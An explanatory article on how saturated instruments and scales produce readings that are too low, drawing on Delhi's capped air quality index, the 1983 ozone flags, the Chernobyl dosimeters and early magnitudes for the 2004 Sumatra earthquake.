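# Instrument and scale saturation as a cause of early underestimation

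## What it means for a measurement to saturate

A measurement saturates when the reading stops rising, or nearly stops, while the quantity being measured keeps growing. This happens in physical sensors, calculated scales and written tests. It matters most in emergencies, because the largest events are the most likely to exceed what an instrument or scale can show, and the resulting number is too low but looks like a normal reading. Radiation meters at the Chernobyl nuclear plant stopped at their maximum in 1986. The first magnitudes calculated for the earthquakes off Sumatra in 2004 and off Tohoku, Japan, in 2011 were too small. Artificial intelligence (AI) models now solve nearly all the tasks in some of the benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks, that researchers use to compare them. People may blame readings like these for a slow or weak reaction, sometimes wrongly.

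### Hard and soft ceilings

The ceiling is the highest value that an instrument, scale or test can return. In the simplest model the reading follows the true value up to the ceiling and then stays there:

reading = min(true value, ceiling)

A measurement saturates when the true quantity keeps rising but the reading rises little or not at all. For example, a kitchen scale whose dial ends at 5 kg correctly reads 3 kg for a 3 kg bag of flour, but it reads 5 kg for both a 7 kg pumpkin and a 12 kg sack of potatoes. The reading is 2 kg too low for the pumpkin and 7 kg too low for the sack, so above 5 kg the error grows by a kilogram for each kilogram of load. A reading at or beyond the ceiling is called an off-scale reading, and it shows only that the true value is at least that high. If the cook writes down "5 kg" instead of "5 kg or more", the record no longer shows that the load may have been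 heavier.

Saturation is harder to notice in an average than in a single reading. Suppose the cook weighs a 2 kg bag and an 8 kg bag on the same scale, which can't read above 5 kg. The true average is 5 kg, but the average of the two readings is 3.5 kg. That is well within the scale's range, so nobody has a reason to suspect it.

In the softer form of saturation, the reading keeps rising with the true value, but by less and less. Suppose the reading is 100x / (x + 100), where x is the true value. A true value of 100 gives a reading of 50, 300 gives 75, 900 gives 90 and 1,900 gives 95. Near the middle of this scale, one extra point represents about 4 units of the real quantity, but between 90 and 91 it represents about 111. A small error in a high reading therefore produces a very large error in the estimate of the true value, and the user sees no obvious sign of saturation, such as a needle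 stuck at the end of its dial.

Delhi's air quality index combines both forms of saturation. India's Central Pollution Control Board converts the concentration of fine particles, known as PM2.5, into a score from 0 to 500. According to Hindustan Times' *No 'severe' air day in Delhi this Nov* (2026), each extra microgram per cubic metre (µg/m³) just below 120 adds more than three points to the hourly score. Above 120, each adds less than one, and the score reaches its maximum of 500 at about 420 µg/m³. An hour at 1,000 µg/m³ therefore gets the same score as an hour at 420.

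The newspaper also found that the board scores each hour and then averages the 24 scores, although the board's documents describe averaging the concentrations and scoring once. This has the same problem as the kitchen-scale average. The official figure for 9 November 2026 was 344, "very poor", but the documented method gives 414, "severe".

### Where the ceiling sits

Instrument saturation occurs when the sensor itself reaches the most it can register. In a photograph of a dim room with a bright window, the window comes out as a flat white patch because every pixel there has registered as much light as it can, and editing cannot recover the clouds outside.

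Saturation can also occur in a number calculated from sensors that work correctly, which is called scale saturation. On the night of the Diwali festival in November 2026, a monitor at Mundka in west Delhi measured 3,744 µg/m³ of PM2.5, according to Hindustan Times' *PM2.5 readings of 1K+ excluded from AQI*. An index that runs from 0 to 500 cannot express that level. Gufran Beig, who founded the government-backed air quality service SAFAR, told the BBC's *Why India caps pollution reading at 500 when the air is far more toxic* (2025) that the designers chose this ceiling because they assumed the effect on health would be the same beyond it and wanted to avoid panic. Some earthquake magnitude scales also saturate, although nobody chose a cap for them.

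The third place where a measurement can saturate is the set of tasks or categories that people use for reporting. Suppose two pupils score 20 out of 20 on an arithmetic test. One was at the edge of her ability and the other could have managed a much harder paper, but the test has no harder questions to tell them apart. AI benchmarks have the same kind of ceiling. So does a form whose last box reads "4 or more children", although the "or more" shows that the true number may be higher.

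Where a measurement saturates determines what anyone can recover later. If a sensor saturates, only a different instrument can supply the lost information. If a scale saturates, the raw readings usually still exist, so an analyst can go back to them. If a test saturates, someone has to write harder tasks and run it again.

A measurement can also be subject to more than one ceiling. The particle monitors that India installed for the launch of the index in 2015 had a calibrated range of 0 to 1,000 µg/m³, the index ends at 500, and the top health category, "severe", begins at 401. When critics objected to the cap on the index in 2026, the board used the ceiling on the health categories to defend it, replying that a higher number would not change the category. Beig now wants the cap removed, arguing that most published research shows symptoms getting worse as pollution rises further.

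### Low readings with other causes

Averaging more readings reduces random noise but does not correct saturation, which shifts every affected reading in the same direction. *Random error*, a glossary entry by the calibration company Beamex, defines that error as a single measurement minus the mean of a large number of measurements of the same value. By this definition, the 7 kg pumpkin's readings have no random error, because the dial would show 5 kg every time even if the pumpkin were weighed fifty times. Unusually close agreement among readings at the top of a scale is therefore a reason to suspect saturation.

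Unlike a saturated instrument, one that has stopped working leaves a gap in the record. Information is lost, but nobody can mistake the gap for a measurement. For example, NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried an infrared ozone sensor called LIMS. The sensor lasted about seven months, until the coolant for its detectors ran out, and produced no readings after that (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*).

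Cases that nobody counts also make a figure too low. A tally of influenza that includes only people who went to a doctor misses cases in mild winters as well as bad ones, so it is too low even without a ceiling. If the laboratory can run only 100 tests a day, the tally does have a ceiling and will saturate in a large outbreak. Delhi had a related problem in 2026. The city had added 20 monitoring stations since the previous Diwali, and Hindustan Times found that 13 of them recorded about 35% less PM2.5 than older stations nearby. From 1 to 9 November, the official index ran a median of 15 points below the average of the older network. The newspaper could not tell whether the sites or the instruments explained the gap. Either way, the new stations' lower readings pulled the average down, an effect separate from the cap at 500.

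### The ozone readings of 1983

Software that rejects extreme readings produces data that look much like saturation. The best-known example concerns the ozone hole, the severe springtime thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica. Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey announced it in May 1985 using ground measurements. NASA had been mapping ozone from the Nimbus-7 satellite since 1978, and a story soon spread that its computers had discarded the low values as errors.

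The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim investigated the story that NASA's software had thrown out low ozone readings over Antarctica in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (*IMS Bulletin*, 1990). The article includes a letter from Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's ozone processing team, who wrote that the software never threw data out. It flagged any value below 180 Dobson units (the unit for the total amount of ozone overhead), because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and some of them were bound to be faulty. In July 1984, while processing the data for October 1983, the team noticed a sudden jump in the number of "ozone too low" flags. McPeters traced the myth to a colleague who had given a wrong answer on the television programme *NOVA*.

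Bhartia and McPeters explain that the software needed a limit because its algorithm relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height to convert ultraviolet light scattered by the atmosphere into an amount of ozone. The totals in these profiles ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units, and the algorithm could not reliably process anything far outside that range. To map lower values in 1985, the team extended the profiles for 200 and 250 units in a straight line to lower totals. The resulting maps were close to later ones made with correct profiles, so the signal at the satellite had kept changing as the ozone fell. The processing had imposed the lower limit, and the scientists could remove it afterwards because they still had the measurements.

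A second instrument delayed the NASA team. They checked the satellite against the ground station at the South Pole, which was reporting about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. The station's observers had taken their readings at the wrong wavelengths, and its scientists later declared the data erroneous. Pawan Bhartia, a member of the team, told Hansen (2012) in an interview for NASA that by December 1984 they were highly confident the effect was real. They submitted an abstract for a conference to be held in Prague in August 1985, but Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference.

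Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team here, and not everyone remembers the episode so favourably. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, broadly supports them, but a reader's comment below his post quotes an interview in which Farman recalled that NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was told how much. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, describes an earlier missed chance. As a young programmer in 1978, he plotted where the algorithm had failed on satellite data from 1970–71. One type of failure, ozone below a limit he recalled as 200 units, clustered over Antarctica. The senior scientists discussed his plot for most of an hour but left the matter unresolved. NASA was arguably slow to act on its flags, but Farman himself agreed that it had not deleted the data.

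Delhi's software goes further than NASA's did, because it leaves high readings out of the air quality index. The national pollution board confirmed in November 2026 that its system treats hourly particle readings above 1,000 µg/m³ as out of range and excludes them. The limit dates from the monitors of 2015. ETV Bharat's *CPCB Acknowledges Pollution Readings Above 999 µg/m³ Excluded From AQI Calculation* (2026) cites environment ministry sources who said that newer instruments had since come in but the method had stayed the same. Business Today's *Delhi’s Diwali air hit 3,744 as 125 pollution readings went missing* reports that all 125 missing station-hours were above 1,000 µg/m³ on the city pollution committee's website, and that the highest value in the national board's record for Diwali night was exactly 1,000.

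Leaving an hour out lowers the day's average more than capping it at 500 does, because the average then includes only the remaining, cleaner hours.

### Three questions about cause

When a low number and a poor response occur together, three questions test whether saturation links them.

1. Was the event above the ceiling?
2. Did someone pass the ceiling on as if it were a value?
3. Would a correct value have changed a decision?

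Saturation counts as a cause of the poor response only if the event exceeded the instrument's ceiling, the people in charge mistook the capped reading for the true value, and they would have acted differently with the right number. If the event was below the ceiling, the number was low for some other reason, such as a faulty instrument or missing cases. If the people in charge received the reading as a minimum, such as "5 kg or more", and understood it, it did not mislead them, even if they then responded poorly. If they would have acted the same way with the right number, the wrong one made no difference to the outcome. Even when all three conditions hold, other causes may also have contributed.

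The ozone case fails at the first question because the low values were in the data all along, and an ordinary error at the South Pole cast doubt on them. It probably also fails at the third. Gavin Schmidt argues that if Farman had not reported the hole, other groups would have done so soon enough, and this would have affected the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, in much the same way.

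On Diwali night in Delhi, pollution was far above the ceiling of the index. The official figure of 344 concealed this because it averaged the capped hours with the others and left out the worst ones. The third question is harder to answer than the first two. Restoring the released readings raises the figure only to about 360 by the board's own method, although Outlook India's *Delhi Smog After Diwali* (2026) notes that some stations' readings were still missing from that estimate. The documented method described above gives 414.

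The region's emergency plan has a "severe" band from 401 to 450 and a "severe plus" band above that, according to NDTV Profit's *Delhi AQI Worsens Ahead Of Diwali, GRAP Stage 3 Restrictions Imposed* (2026). As a precaution, the authorities had already imposed the plan's Stage III restrictions on 6 November, stopping construction work and moving the younger school classes online. They lifted the restrictions only on 17 November, when the index had fallen to 204, as DNA's *Delhi-NCR Air Quality* (2026) reported. Neither corrected figure is above 450, so reporting either one would probably not have led to tougher restrictions that night. A resident with asthma deciding whether to go outside at 2am might well have acted differently on seeing 3,744, but there is no evidence of what residents would have done.

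The answer to the third question can therefore differ between decisions within the same event. The question is easiest to answer when a written rule ties an action to a number, as Delhi's plan does. Without such a rule, the best evidence is usually what the same people did once they learned the correct figure.

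## Instruments that stop at their maximum: the dosimeters at Chernobyl

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed the reactor of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine during a test of its electrical equipment. The instrument that most of the staff relied on to measure radiation had a maximum reading far below the true level. People often cite this as a case in which saturation caused deaths. Documents and memoirs from the plant partly support that claim, but they also show that some people had higher readings the same morning, and that ordinary instruments could measure nearly all the radiation levels in Pripyat, the town next to the plant.

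### Roentgens and dose rates

The roentgen (R) is an older unit for the amount of gamma radiation or X-rays, based on the electric charge they free in air. For a person exposed to gamma rays, one roentgen corresponds to roughly 0.01 gray (Gy), the modern unit for the energy the body absorbs. The dose rate is the dose a person receives per unit of time, so the total dose is the rate multiplied by the length of exposure. *Untitled report by Lt. Col. V.P. Alekseyev and Major V.D. Kohan* (1986) gave 17 roentgens as the largest single dose that Soviet civil-defence rules allowed for a civilian in peacetime. Half of the people who receive about 500 roentgens die within 30 days.

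The common instruments at Chernobyl measured in microroentgens (millionths of a roentgen) per second, and their scale ended at 1,000. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the ceiling in roentgens per hour is:

1,000 µR/s × 3,600 s/h = 3,600,000 µR/h = 3.6 R/h

At 3.6 roentgens per hour, a civilian would reach the 17-roentgen limit in about four hours and 43 minutes and receive 500 roentgens in almost six days. A manager who believed that reading would have thought the problem was serious but that there was still time to work.

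### The instruments at hand

Nikolai Gorbachenko, the dosimetrist (radiation monitor) on duty for Unit 4, later testified that the unit's display panels went dead at once and that the instruments for the neighbouring Unit 3 went off scale. That left portable instruments, and accounts of the night mention four of them.

| Instrument | Top of the scale | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| DRGZ radiometer | 1,000 µR/s (3.6 R/h) | Went off scale everywhere Gorbachenko took it |
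| High-range instrument at his post | 1,000 R/h | Burned out when he switched it on |
| High-range instrument in a locker | 1,000 or 10,000 R/h (accounts differ) | Rubble blocked the way to the locker |
| DP-5, a military survey meter | Usually 200 R/h (250 in one account) | The plant's civil-defence chief used it and later lent it out |

The plant therefore owned instruments that could have measured much higher dose rates, but the man responsible for taking the measurements could not use them. The shortage had more to do with storage and maintenance than with what Soviet industry could build.

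Radiation monitoring at the plant also had faults besides the instruments' ceiling. Soviet experts presented their findings to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in August 1986. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) states that the measuring system built into the unit had broken down completely. It preliminarily concludes that most of the radiation instruments did not work properly in such intense fields, and that many gave wrong or very inaccurate data.

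In a very intense radiation field, some detectors can go silent instead of staying at their maximum reading. A Geiger counter registers radiation as separate pulses and needs a moment to recover after each one. If new radiation arrives before the tube has recovered, the counter can stop clicking altogether, and a user who doesn't know this may think the area is safe.

### How high the radiation was

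The usual estimate for the worst places inside the building is 5.6 roentgens per second, or about 20,000 per hour, which is 5,600 times the ceiling of the DRGZ. At that rate a person would exceed the civilian limit in three seconds and receive 500 roentgens in a minute and a half. *Deaths due to radiation exposure during Chernobyl Disaster* gives this estimate, but it is a Memorial University teaching page whose numbers come from Wikipedia, so it is weak evidence by itself. The order of magnitude is plausible, though, because Soviet teams later lowered sensors from helicopters over the centre of the reactor and measured more than 10,000 roentgens per hour, according to the IAEA.

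Rates like these occurred close to the open core or to pieces of fuel. Elsewhere around the unit the radiation was weaker, but still far above 3.6 roentgens per hour. Nikolai Karpan, a nuclear-safety specialist at the plant, borrowed a DP-5 and walked round Unit 4 on the first morning. In *First days of the Chernobyl accident*, he recalls no more than 50 roentgens per hour at 35 to 40 metres from the reactor, 50 to 70 between the last two turbines, and up to 200 close to turbine 8. These values are about 14 to 56 times the ceiling of the DRGZ. The scale of a DP-5 normally ends at 200 roentgens per hour, so the rate beside turbine 8 may have been higher.

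The injuries provide a check that does not depend on any dosimeter. Doctors diagnosed acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a large dose to the whole body, in 203 of about 300 people admitted to hospital. They identified the most serious cases within 4 to 12 hours by how quickly and severely the first symptoms appeared. They also counted lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell that radiation kills quickly. The count falls faster and further after a larger dose, but it cannot fall below zero, so this method also has a limit at very high doses.

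Counting damaged chromosomes gave a more exact estimate of dose. Radiation breaks chromosomes, and a damaged cell sometimes joins the pieces wrongly, producing a dicentric, which has two centromeres (the points by which a dividing cell pulls its chromosomes apart) instead of one. Biologists grow lymphocytes from a blood sample, count the dicentrics under a microscope and compare the result with counts from blood exposed to known doses. At Chernobyl this took at least 48 to 55 hours after the blood was drawn, and the counting was laborious. The IAEA considered the method particularly suitable there because the radiation had reached the patients' bodies fairly evenly.

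Soviet scientists also checked the biological estimates against physical ones. *Radiological consequences of the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union*, by Ilyin and Pavlovskij, reports a comparison for 93 people who worked on the accident. The ratio between the two estimates averaged 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so the methods agreed well for the group, but the two estimates for one person could easily differ by half.

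The patients with radiation syndrome had received about 2 to 16 Gy, or roughly 200 to 1,600 roentgens. In a field of 3.6 roentgens per hour, even the lowest of these doses would take more than two days to build up, and the highest almost 19 days. A worker who received 200 roentgens over five hours must have been in an average field of 40 roentgens per hour, 11 times the dosimeters' ceiling. Radiation levels were therefore above the ceiling, even if the figure of 5.6 roentgens per second is wrong.

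### How a minimum became a maximum

Gorbachenko knew that his reading was only a minimum. By his own testimony, he told Aleksandr Akimov, the shift chief of Unit 4, that the instrument was off scale everywhere at 1,000 microroentgens per second. He added that the rate was probably about 4 roentgens per hour, and that if so, they could work for about five hours. This guess was just above the instrument's maximum, but he had no measurement to support it, and the true rate could equally have been 40 or 4,000 roentgens per hour.

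The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, reached the control room at about half past two. According to a later account by an engineer who was not there, Akimov told him that the radiometer showed 1,000 microroentgens per second, and Bryukhanov answered that this was not much. Bryukhanov's written report is firmer evidence than this account, because Akimov died within weeks and nobody can now confirm the wording.

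*On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP* (Bryukhanov, 1986), a secret report dated 26 April, put the radiation in direct proximity to the accident at "up to 1000 mkr/sec" (microroentgens per second). Gorbachenko's reading had meant at least 1,000, but the report gave that number as a maximum. A reader in Kyiv or Moscow could not tell from the report that 1,000 was the end of the instrument's scale. Bryukhanov had time to ask about the reading, because his report mentions that a reactor operator was still missing at 8 a.m., and so was written more than six hours after the explosion.

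The director's figures for Pripyat do not have this problem. He gave 4 to 14 microroentgens per second at 3 a.m. and 2 to 4 at 7 a.m. Karpan reproduces a log from the plant's outdoor monitoring laboratory whose 3 a.m. readings convert to between 4 and 12 microroentgens per second. The director was therefore passing on real measurements for the town, in the same report and unit as the false maximum for the reactor.

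Some other official figures were too low for reasons other than saturation. *Untitled notice about the categories of the population and body parts* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1986), signed on 26 April, gives 20 to 25 microroentgens per second for the grounds of the plant. An instrument with a scale of 1,000 can easily measure 25, so whoever supplied that figure either measured well away from Unit 4 or left out the higher readings. According to Karpan, Boris Shcherbina (a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers) and two senior officials told a press conference in Moscow on 6 May that the rate around Unit 4 was about 15 milliroentgens (thousandths of a roentgen) per hour. The ceiling of the DRGZ is 240 times higher than that, so saturation cannot explain the figure, though concealment or gross error could.

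The figure of 1,000 appears again in Produnov and Yeremin's *Report on Radiation Situation* (1986), which covers conditions at 8 a.m. on 1 May. They put the level in the disaster zone at "up to 1000 micro roentgen per second" and wrote that the rate above the reactor had fallen from 300 to 200 roentgens per hour during 30 April. A rate of 200 roentgens per hour is about 55,600 microroentgens per second.

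This may be the same ceiling, either because someone repeated the old figure or because a survey team was still using a DRGZ. The identical number and wording five days later are suspicious, and Karpan puts rates in the area of the plant at 5 to 300 roentgens per hour at around that time. But the figure could also be accurate if "disaster zone" meant a wide area around the plant and 3.6 roentgens per hour was the true maximum along some route through it. The specialists evidently had data from better instruments, since no DRGZ can show 200 or 300 roentgens per hour. A copied or repeated ceiling seems more likely, but we can't be sure from the report.

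The same report uses two units that are easy to confuse. It gives 550 to 1,200 microroentgens per hour for Kyiv and 1,000 microroentgens per second for the disaster zone, so the rate in the zone was at least 3,000 times higher.

### Higher readings on the first day

Serafim Vorobyov, head of the plant's civil-defence staff, had a DP-5 on the first morning. According to one engineer's later account, even this instrument went off its scale at several places in the unit and near the rubble, and when Vorobyov reported this, Bryukhanov told him the instrument was broken. Military Review's *Chernobyl notebook. Part 4* also records that Vorobyov's more accurate information went unused, but this comes from the same engineer's account and is not independent confirmation.

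The time of Vorobyov's first measurements is uncertain. In the English text of Karpan's memoir, Vorobyov says that a telephone operator called him at 4:58 a.m., while the engineer's account places him at the plant at about 2:30 a.m. The difference matters more for Bryukhanov's first telephone call to Moscow, at about 3 a.m., than for his written report, which he completed after 8 a.m.

Fallout samples also pointed to a destroyed reactor. At about noon Vitaly Perminov, who ran the plant's spectrometry laboratory, told Karpan that every sample contained particles of nuclear fuel, which could have reached the ground only if the core was open. About 17% of the activity came from neptunium, an element that forms inside a working reactor. Karpan writes that these findings went first to the deputy chief engineer for science and then to Bryukhanov.

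From 4 p.m. a team with an armoured vehicle measured radiation at five fixed points every two hours. Near the north wall of Unit 4, the rate was about 20 roentgens per hour in the morning and at midday, and about 200 by midnight. Karpan's own interpretation is that a renewed chain reaction in the fuel caused the rise. After each round the team reported to Bryukhanov and the chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, who telephoned the results to the government commission in Pripyat. So from that afternoon the people making decisions were receiving readings well above 3.6 roentgens per hour.

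### What a correct reading would have changed

Bryukhanov's report also clearly shows that the second question, whether someone passed on the dosimeters' maximum reading as if it were a measurement, can be answered yes. The third question is whether the correct value would have changed what people did, and the answer differs for the workers at the plant and the residents of Pripyat.

The ceiling probably did the most harm by making the limits on working time too long. A radiation-safety manager reportedly told operators that the instrument was off scale at 1,000 microroentgens per second and that they could work for five hours, based on a permitted dose of 25 rem (for gamma rays, one rem is about one roentgen). This dose fits the notice of 26 April, which gives an annual limit of 5 rem and allows five times that over a whole emergency. Dividing 25 by an assumed 5 roentgens per hour gives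 five hours. The same rule allows half an hour at the 50 roentgens per hour that Karpan measured outside, seven and a half minutes at 200, and less than five seconds beside exposed fuel at 20,000.

A correct reading would therefore have changed the result of a rule that people were already using. Some men would probably have stayed at their posts to prevent a larger fire, but they could have taken turns or kept away from the worst places. The manager knew that the instrument was off scale, but the calculation was wrong because it used a guess only slightly above the instrument's maximum.

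The low readings are a less certain explanation for the attempt to cool a reactor that no longer existed. For hours, managers ordered staff to pump water towards the core, and people received large doses opening valves by hand. Memorial University attributes this to the low readings, which it says led Akimov to assume that the reactor was intact. But in Karpan's account, Akimov told the plant's shift supervisor at 3:40 a.m. that a "general radiological accident", the highest category, had occurred, and reported the same to the director. Karpan is openly defending his colleagues, but because the accounts conflict, little can be said with confidence about what Akimov believed.

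Other evidence points to disbelief among the managers. Two trainees came back from the reactor hall and said it was gone. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, reportedly told them they had misunderstood what they saw. At about 10 a.m. another senior engineer, Anatoly Sitnikov, who had looked down on the reactor from a roof, told Fomin and Bryukhanov that it was destroyed, but the pumping continued. Managers who rejected eyewitness accounts might well have rejected a high reading too, as Bryukhanov reportedly did with Vorobyov's. The low readings probably made it easier for them to believe that the reactor was intact, but they kept believing it despite a good deal of evidence against it. According to the IAEA, the pumping stopped when the staff realised that contaminated water was flowing from Unit 4 towards Units 1 and 2.

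Military Review states that the plant's low readings of 3 to 5 roentgens per hour also failed to alert the staff of the local medical unit. This may have delayed protective measures in the hospital, but it probably had little effect on which patients were sent for specialist treatment, because doctors chose them within hours based on their symptoms.

Saturation explains much less of the delay in evacuating Pripyat. Ilyin and Pavlovskij give 14 to 140 milliroentgens per hour in some of the town's streets up to 9 p.m. on 26 April. The evacuation began at 2 p.m. the next day, more than 36 hours after the explosion, and ended at 5 p.m. By then the rate was 0.36 to 0.54 roentgens per hour in most of the town and 0.72 to 1.0 near Kurchatov Street, the area closest to the plant. A DRGZ that stops at 3.6 roentgens per hour can measure all of these rates. Karpan mentions spots in Pripyat with up to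 50 roentgens per hour, but the lower readings were enough to show that the town was contaminated.

Karpan argues that director Bryukhanov's own figures already required a public warning. Under the rules he cites, the authorities had to inform residents at 0.05 milliroentgens per hour. They also had to sound a siren at 200 milliroentgens per hour. Bryukhanov's figures for 3 a.m. convert to between 14 and 50 milliroentgens per hour, roughly 300 to 1,000 times the level for informing residents. In the log that Karpan reproduces, one measuring point had passed the siren level by 7:20 p.m. on 26 April, and every point with a reading had reached it by 11 a.m. the next day.

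The evacuation rule depended instead on the total dose that residents were likely to receive, and it gives the authorities a partial defence. Below 25 rad (about 25 roentgens), no emergency measures were necessary; between 25 and 75, the authorities could decide according to local conditions; at 75 or more, they had to act. A person standing outdoors in a constant field would take more than a week to reach 25 roentgens at 140 milliroentgens per hour, but less than two days at 0.54 roentgens per hour. Ilyin and Pavlovskij, who worked at a Soviet government institute, say that the authorities ordered the evacuation when forecasts showed that residents might exceed the lower level.

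Estimates put the gamma-ray dose at only 0.015 to 0.05 gray (Gy) for most residents and no more than 0.1 Gy for even the most exposed groups. Chromosome tests on people who had spent long periods outdoors gave an average of 0.13 Gy, slightly above that estimated maximum but below the evacuation level of 0.25 Gy.

A correct reading from the reactor could have mattered to such a forecast, because it would have suggested that the core was open and still releasing radioactive material, so the rates in Pripyat were likely to rise when the wind changed. But by noon the plant's managers had learned the same thing from the fuel particles, and the commission received the armoured vehicle's readings that evening.

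Karpan's behaviour shows what an informed resident might have done. When he heard about the fuel particles, he telephoned his wife and told her to close the windows and pack for the children. At about 2 p.m. he tried to drive the family out of Pripyat, but an armed policeman under orders to let no one leave stopped them at the edge of the town. They got through only with the help of a police captain Karpan knew. On his way back he met groups of children going to look at the destroyed reactor.

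Accounts conflict on what other residents were told. According to the IAEA, which relied on the Soviet presentations, the authorities instructed people on the morning of 26 April to stay indoors and sent volunteers from door to door with iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid gland. Karpan writes that the authorities gave no warning and distributed no iodine. He also recalls that Bryukhanov said he had no right to order an evacuation. Vorobyov, whom Karpan quotes, thought that local officials waited for their superiors because they did not trust their own judgement. He could not explain why the senior officers who then arrived gave no warning either.

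In July 1987 a Soviet court held Bryukhanov responsible for part of the delay and sentenced him to ten years in a labour camp. The official news agency Tass reported that he had failed to order an immediate evacuation of the plant (Los Angeles Times, *Chernobyl Director, 2 Aides Get 10 Years in Labor Camp*, 1987). The instruments' upper limit helps explain why people at the plant stayed too long in dangerous places, but the system of waiting for orders and the decision to keep the danger secret mattered far more for the residents of Pripyat.

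### Fukushima and Three Mile Island

In August 2013, workers at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, which a tsunami had wrecked in 2011, were checking tanks of contaminated water for leaks. Near one tank they recorded 100 millisieverts per hour, the highest reading their instrument could show. (The sievert measures radiation dose according to the harm it does to the body.) At the end of the month they measured about 1,800 with an instrument that had a higher range. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, explained that the earlier instrument had reached its limit. The change of instrument could have produced the whole difference, although many news reports described an 18-fold increase. The radiation was mostly beta rays, which weaken quickly with distance, so the error mainly concerned workers close to the tank.

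During the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the plant's computer printed question marks instead of a number when a temperature sensor in the core went above 700 °F (about 370 °C). Readers could not mistake a question mark for a normal reading, as they could Bryukhanov's "up to 1000", but they also could not tell from it whether the core was too hot or the sensor had failed. Technicians then measured the sensors' electrical signals by hand and found some temperatures above 2,000 °F, but other readings were so low that the supervisors distrusted the whole set.

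## Why earthquake magnitudes stop rising, and the first figures for Sumatra in 2004

At Chernobyl the sensors reached their limit, but an earthquake's calculated magnitude can be far too low even when every seismometer works correctly, because the traditional calculations use only a small part of what the instruments record. The best-known example is the earthquake that began under the sea off northern Sumatra on 26 December 2004. Its tsunami left about 228,000 people dead or missing around the Indian Ocean. The first public magnitude was 8.0, while later estimates run from 9.1 to 9.3. By the measure seismologists now prefer, the earthquake was 45 to 90 times as large as the first figure implied.

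### Magnitudes based on one period

A seismometer records the movement of the ground as a wavy line. The time that one full swing takes is the wave's period, and the number of swings per second is its frequency. A large earthquake sends out waves with periods from a fraction of a second to many minutes, but each of the older magnitude scales uses only the waves near one fixed period. The analyst measures their amplitude (the height of the swing), takes the logarithm and corrects for the distance to the earthquake:

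magnitude = log₁₀(amplitude) + distance correction

An increase of one unit therefore means waves ten times as high at that period. The formula sets no maximum, but in practice the scales level off, as Hanks and Kanamori explain in *A Moment Magnitude Scale* (1979).

| Scale | Waves it uses | Levels off near |
|---|---|---|
| Local magnitude (ML), Charles Richter's original scale | Largest swing at fairly close stations, period about 1 second | 7 |
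| Body-wave magnitude (mb) | Waves through the Earth's interior, period about 1 second | 7 |
| Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) | Waves along the Earth's surface, period about 20 seconds | 8.3 |

These limits are approximate. A 1952 earthquake in Kern County, California, had a local magnitude of 7.2, slightly above the usual limit. Its surface-wave magnitude was 7.7, and Hanks and Kanamori attribute the gap to the local scale levelling off. National scales used for fast estimates can level off too. Japan's first figure for the 2011 Tohoku earthquake was 7.9, and the final figure was 9.0.

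### Seismic moment

Seismologists now describe the size of an earthquake by its seismic moment, which depends on what happened at the fault. Lay and Kanamori (2011), in *Insights from the great 2011 Japan earthquake*, give the standard formulas:

M₀ = μ × A × D

Mw = (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1) / 1.5

Here M₀ is the seismic moment in newton metres, μ is the stiffness of the rock, A is the area of fault that slipped, D is the average distance it slipped, and Mw is the moment magnitude. Because the formula divides by 1.5, an increase of one unit in Mw corresponds to 10^1.5 (about 32) times as much moment.

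Menke, Abend and colleagues (2006), in *Review of the Source Characteristics of the Great Sumatra-Andaman Islands Earthquake*, work out a rough value for Sumatra. They take a fault 1,200 km long and 250 km wide, an average slip of 5 metres and a stiffness of 7 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre:

M₀ = (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹¹) × 5 ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ N m

Mw = (23.02 − 9.1) / 1.5 ≈ 9.3

The result doesn't depend much on the exact inputs. The same review also reports a width of 200 km, which gives a magnitude of 9.2.

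Hiroo Kanamori introduced the moment magnitude scale in *The energy release in great earthquakes* (1977) because older scales underestimated the largest earthquakes. He defined it to agree with surface-wave magnitude for faults up to about 100 km long and to keep rising for longer ones. Moment magnitude has no upper limit, although a hurried estimate of it can still be too low.

### Why the short waves stop growing

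An earthquake starts at one point, and the break spreads along the fault at two or three kilometres per second. According to the US Geological Survey's page *Tsunami Generation from the 2004 M=9.1 Sumatra-Andaman Earthquake*, the break off Sumatra took about eight minutes to travel 1,200 km.

A wave with a period much longer than the rupture "sees" the whole fault as a single push, so the contributions from all its parts add up. In a wave with a much shorter period, the contributions from different parts arrive out of step and partly cancel. A graph of wave strength against frequency, called the source spectrum, is therefore flat at long periods and falls away at short ones. The bend lies at the corner frequency, which is roughly one divided by the duration of the rupture. A simple model of this curve is:

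amplitude at frequency f = M₀ / (1 + (f / fc)²)

where fc is the corner frequency. On the flat part, f is much smaller than fc and the amplitude is proportional to the moment. Far above the corner, the amplitude is close to M₀ × (fc / f)².

The corner frequency falls as earthquakes get bigger. If a fault's length, width and slip all double, its moment becomes eight times as large, but the rupture takes only twice as long to cross it. Duration therefore grows as the cube root of the moment, and the corner frequency falls by the same factor.

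From Mw 8 to Mw 9, the moment grows 31.6 times and the corner frequency falls by a factor of 3.16, the cube root of 31.6. Waves on the flat part of the spectrum, below the corner frequency, become 31.6 times as high. Far above the corner, the larger moment multiplies the amplitude by 31.6, but the lower corner frequency divides it by 3.16², or 10, so the waves become only 3.16 times as high. The base-10 logarithm of 3.16 is 0.5, so a magnitude scale that uses these waves rises by 0.5 when the moment magnitude rises by 1.

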